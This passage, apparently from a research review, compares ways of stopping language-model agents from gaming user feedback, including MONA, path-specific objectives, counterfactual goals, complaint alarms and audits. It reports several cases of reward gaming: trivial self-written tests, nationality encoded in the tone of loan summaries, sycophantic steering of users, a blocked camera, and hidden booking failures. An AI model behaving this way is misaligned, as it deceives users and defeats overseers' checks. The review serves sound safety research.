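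Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if users' preferences had stayed the same or followed some other default. Preferences changed more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

The simulated users' preferences still changed, though, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations altered their preferences somewhat, and accurate ones did so faster by repeating the same topics. The method removes the reward for changing users but allows changes that happen as a side effect. The sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation drove users towards false beliefs just by supporting what they had said, and the method would not prevent this.

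The method also requires a causal model of how the agent affects its users and a way to observe their beliefs or preferences. Experiments alone can't supply the necessary comparison for effects over more than one step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide which parts of a person count as delicate.

### Rewarding only the next step

Farquhar later led work on a different method, which removes the reward for plans that pay off several steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent on the reward for its next step only. That reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later:

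r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent can still follow a long plan if the overseer thinks each step is sensible, but it gets no credit for rewards that arrive later. A health assistant would therefore gain nothing from lowering a user's expectations this month to get better ratings next month, unless the overseer approved.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. When trained with MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

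In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made each decision from its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

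The language-model tests lasted only two steps. A third test used a small grid in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a 2026 follow-up, reproduced the difference between ordinary training and MONA in that grid and began testing learned approval signals.

MONA can't stop gaming that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophantic replies as an example, and a false booking confirmation is another, because it earns its rating immediately. Of the four settings that Williams and colleagues studied, MONA would matter most for action advice, where the first reply got credit for the user's later good mood. The agent can still try to mislead whoever gives the approval. If that person is the user, MONA amounts to training on single ratings.

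MONA and RLHS conflict over whether feedback should depend on outcomes. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. They use this result to argue against hindsight feedback. The objection is strong when the outcome measure is flawed, as it was in the loan data, where discrimination produced the answers counted as correct. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the outcome measure is whether the television has 8K resolution, which is close to what the customer cares about and a better guide than the customer's prediction. A developer has to judge whether the outcome measure or people's forecasts are less reliable.

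Even when MONA works, it can keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. For example, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025; they preferred better monitoring.

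### Asking what the user would have said

Giving an agent a short horizon doesn't determine where its goal comes from. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way to stop the agent in the envelope example from writing its own goal, which is to tell it to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but the message no longer affects its goal.

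The developer picks a default policy, and the agent pursues the goal that its learning process would have produced under that policy. If the fitness assistant must follow the answer its user would have given in the morning, it gains nothing by asking in the evening. In the career grid, the agent that always followed the mother used this method, with walking straight to her as the default, and it never avoided a question to keep an easier goal.

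The method prevents the agent from influencing which goal it gets, but the agent may still hide how badly it is pursuing that goal. A developer also has to work out what a user would have said in a situation that never happened. If the default is an AI that stays switched off, complaints about its behaviour would never have arisen, so the method could ignore them. A neutral assistant would be a better default, but someone has to specify it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that developers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking.

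### Complaints as an alarm

Developers can also keep complaints out of the reward and use them to decide what to investigate. If a customer complains about a booking, someone reads the conversation, checks the tool calls and looks for similar cases. Any change to training depends on what they find. Training doesn't reward the chatbot for soothing or misleading people who might complain, because no complaint lowers its reward. Complaints still reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

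The pressure can return through the choice of which version to release. Suppose 5% of candidate versions have learned to hide failures, and all of these pass a limit on complaints. If only 20% of the honest versions pass, then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%

of the versions that pass are hiding failures. A company that keeps retraining until complaints fall is therefore selecting for concealment, even though complaints never enter the reward. It can reduce this risk by requiring an explanation for each fall in complaints and, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode, by letting behaviour problems block a launch.

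Alarms also miss people who leave without complaining. In Han and colleagues' data from Meta's chatbot, users whose share of thumbs-down feedback was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. Investigators should therefore also look at some abandoned conversations.

Farquhar and colleagues give a broader reason to keep alarms separate from rewards. They compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. The argument is plausible, but their loan test is imperfect evidence for it. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summaries instead of penalising it, and it still hid the information. The penalty therefore can't have been the only cause of the hiding, and the researchers suspect that the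 model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

### Giving user signals less weight

Companies that want to keep training on user feedback can give it less weight. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and hearts either 0.1 or 0.3. Using 0.1 for hearts largely protected helpfulness, but the safety score fell by a similar amount with both weights.

Capping the weight on users' heart reactions works only if the other rewards penalize gaming strongly enough. If an honest reply and a flattering one score the same for helpfulness and safety, even a tiny weight on hearts gives the flattering reply the higher total reward.

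Meta's researchers also suggest using the model that predicts hearts as one of several checks before release. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. But none of those versions was trained directly on hearts, and the correlation could weaken in versions that had learned to score well on the predictor.

Another Meta team used user signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation, and only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The team also removed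 comparisons in which the answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour such superficial features.

Of eight publicly released versions that Nie and colleagues tested, seven increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. A product can therefore improve by its owner's standards without using thumbs ratings as a direct reward. But the annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, so the results provide little evidence about manipulation. Selecting examples by predicted thumbs-ups also still favours whatever earns them.

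### Audits and independent checks

An audit can find harm that nobody complained about. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, the sample needs about 3,000 for the same chance. The conversations must come from the same kinds of users as the training data, since standard prompts may not contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. The auditor must also recognise the harm, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to do in booking and action advice.

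Checking results directly is more reliable when there is a result to check. The airline's records show whether the traveller has a seat on Friday, regardless of what the chatbot claimed or how pleased the traveller was. But the agent must not control the check. In MONA's programming test, for example, the ordinary agent wrote the tests that determined part of its own reward.

Booking records would still miss customers who gave up after the chatbot raised doubts. A developer could detect this by comparing how often customers abandon a booking after a failed tool call and after a successful one. If the chatbot raises doubts mainly after errors, it is probably using them to hide failures. Therapy conversations have no equivalent record, so developers must rely more on expert review and follow-up with users over time.

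### How the countermeasures compare

| Countermeasure | What it prevents or detects | What it misses | Best evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety data | Some openly harmful replies | Harm aimed at particular users | Simulated users; little reduction in harm | Better test scores can mislead developers |
| Filtering by a judge | Harm that the judge recognises | Subtle steering; lessons from borderline cases | Simulated users; mixed results | Judging every training conversation |
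| Agreement penalty | Extra sycophancy from training | Sycophancy already in the model | Theory and best-of-several tests | A reliable detector of mistaken agreement |
| Hindsight ratings | False promises about outcomes | Changed preferences; outcomes left out of the simulation | 200 people tested the finished chatbots | Simulating consequences |
| Path-specific objectives | Reward for changing users | Changes that are side effects | Simulated news service | A causal model of users |
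| MONA | Gaming that needs several steps | Flattery or lies in one reply | Two-step language-model tests and a grid | Good strategies that overseers don't understand |
| Counterfactual goals | Steering which goal the agent learns | Hiding failures | Small grid | Knowing what users would have said |
| Complaints as an alarm | Direct reward for silencing complaints | Unnoticed harm; selection between versions | Mostly reasoning | Investigators' time |
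| Lower weight on user signals | Gaming that other rewards oppose | Gaming that other rewards tolerate | Live tests at Meta | Smaller gains in user ratings |
| Audits of real conversations | Harm that nobody reported | Harm that the auditor can't recognise | Judges tested on simulated conversations | Large samples for rare harms |
| Independent outcome checks | False claims of success | Harm without a measurable result | Separate tests of programs | Access to reliable records |
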